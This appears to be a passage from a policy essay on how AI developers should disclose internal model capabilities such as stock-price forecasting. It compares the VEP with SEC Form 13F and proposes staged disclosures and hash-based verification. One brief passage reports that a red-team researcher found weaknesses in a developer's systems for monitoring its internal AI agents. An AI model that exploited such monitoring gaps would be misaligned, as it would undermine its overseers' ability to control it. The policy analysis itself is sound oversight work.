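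A low disclosure rate would not by itself prove that the board was ignoring its test. Clary argued in 2017 that officials acting in good faith would rarely disclose a flaw if other people were unlikely to find it. That argument is weaker if AI has made rediscovery common. At the fastest rediscovery rate considered earlier, outsiders would find about 81% of secret flaws within a year, so a yearly review would be far too slow. Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, argues in *After the Flood* (2026, with Jason Healey) that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process.

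Form 13F is a better model for AI reporting than the VEP, mainly because it makes publication the default and sets a fixed deadline. The VEP's board includes agencies that benefit from secrecy, and the public sees too little to tell how often the board decides in their favor.

### A model that predicts prices

Suppose a large Californian developer discovers in February 2027 that an unreleased model predicts share prices unusually well. The developer starts trading with its own money in March and soon holds more than $100 million of US shares.

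Form 13F would apply, because it covers companies that manage their own investments as well as fund managers. But a new filer's first form covers the December quarter, so the developer's would be due on 14 February 2028, 11 months after it began trading. The public would then see a list of shares with no mention of a model. If the developer sold everything before the market closed each day, as in the headline-trading strategy, it might never have to file, because the $100 million filing threshold applies to holdings on the last trading day of each month.

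A rule designed for these capabilities could require different disclosures to different audiences at different times. The schedule below is one possibility, and current law requires only parts of it.

| | Before trading starts | Within 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | Any dangerous abilities the developer has found | That the model forecasts much better than public ones; what it may do without a person's approval | Updates every 90 days |
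| Market supervisor, such as the SEC | Which accounts will trade; who can stop the model; how the company keeps its traders away from customers' data | Records linking each order to a version of the model | The trading record, with evidence of how well the model forecasts |
| Public | That the developer trades for itself using AI | A safety summary, marked to show that it omits a commercial capability | That the capability exists and roughly how strong it is |

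Nobody would receive the model's parameters, training methods or current forecasts, except perhaps the supervisor during an investigation. The public would learn early that the developer trades, because customers need to know this before entering unpublished financial accounts into its models. That fact alone reveals little about the models' capabilities, since many companies trade, some of them unsuccessfully.

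The delay would greatly reduce the developer's cost. In the earlier timing example, a private model brings in $300 million a month and its lead lasts 12 months on average. Suppose that announcing the capability shortens the average remaining lead to nine months. An immediate announcement would then cost the developer about $740 million in expected income. Waiting six months reduces the expected cost to a little over $400 million, partly because a rival may have caught up by then. Waiting a year reduces it to less than $250 million.

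A year would also give the developer time to find out whether the edge is real. Even a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 3, about the same as the GPT-4 headline strategy before costs, needs more than five months of live trading before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for its returns.

If the developer wanted more than a year, it could apply for a fixed-length extension, as fund managers do. To avoid rewarding weak requests, the rule could require publication unless the regulator approved the extension before the deadline. The commercial delay should not apply to dangerous capabilities. If the same model turned out to be good at attacking other companies' computers, the developer would need to tell the AI regulator immediately, even if that reduced its trading profits.

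### Leaks and regulators' own interests

The US government has lost control of secrets much more sensitive than a trading record. The Washington Times (2017) links the VEP charter's release to classified hacking tools that leaked from the government. Attackers used them in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Charnock and colleagues recommend the encrypted transfers and confidentiality agreements that auditors already use, but the surest protection against leaks is for the regulator to collect less information and never receive the method.

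Regulators might also profit from what they learn. An official who saw tomorrow's forecasts could trade on them or tip off a friend. Regulators don't need fresh forecasts, though, and old ones are worth much less. A list of hidden positions could also be valuable, but the SEC already receives such lists when managers ask for confidential treatment.

The conflict of interest is greater for models that find software flaws. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean Ball points out that governments are the only fully legitimate organisations with a reason to find flaws, hide them and use them. If companies such as Microsoft get a model like Mythos, they may repair flaws that the US government was exploiting. Ball expects a regulator with sole power over releases to hoard models, and proposes that the government instead license independent private bodies to check developers' claims. He discloses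 his affiliation with a group that has worked on such legislation.

A private checker that inspected several developers would know all their secrets, and its staff could leave for a competitor, as traders do. But it would have no spying operations to protect.

### Reports that nobody can check

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate what its internal models can do, but they think the temptation is weak because regulators could later hold a false report against the company. This may be true of a safety report, but a developer earning $300 million a month from a secret capability has a strong reason to describe it vaguely.

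Outsiders can check some claims if developers give them access. Since Charnock and colleagues submitted their paper, METR has published a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Separately, Anthropic let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking some of its systems for monitoring its internal agents, and the researcher found several new weaknesses.

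A market supervisor could check a forecasting claim without seeing live forecasts. Each morning, the developer would send the supervisor a cryptographic hash of that day's forecasts, then reveal the forecasts a month later. The supervisor could confirm that they matched the hash and compare them with actual price movements. A developer could cheat by submitting poor forecasts and trading on better ones, so the supervisor would also have to compare the forecasts with the developer's trading orders. The accumulated forecasts might help someone imitate the model, which is a reason to inspect them on the developer's premises. Checking only one day in four would reveal less, but confirming a Sharpe ratio of 3 would take 21 months instead of five.

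A duty to report a capability may also discourage developers from testing for it. Charnock and colleagues raise this problem for internal safety practices and suggest confidential reviews as a partial answer. The problem matters less for trading, because any company that trades has to measure its own profits.

### The burden on smaller developers

A long report costs a small company proportionally more than it costs a large one. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come from setting up the first report, since later ones can reuse test results and the summaries that state laws already require. They don't estimate the cost. A start-up below those laws' thresholds would not have the summaries to reuse.

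A size threshold would spare most small developers, but fixed thresholds go out of date. In 2020 the SEC proposed raising the Form 13F threshold from $100 million to $3.5 billion because the US stock market had grown so much since 1975. The 2026 guidance still uses $100 million. For trading models, the threshold could depend on how much the developer trades over the whole month, so that developers couldn't avoid reporting by selling everything on the last day. A small developer with a very profitable model would then have to report, while a much larger one that only sold access to its models would not.
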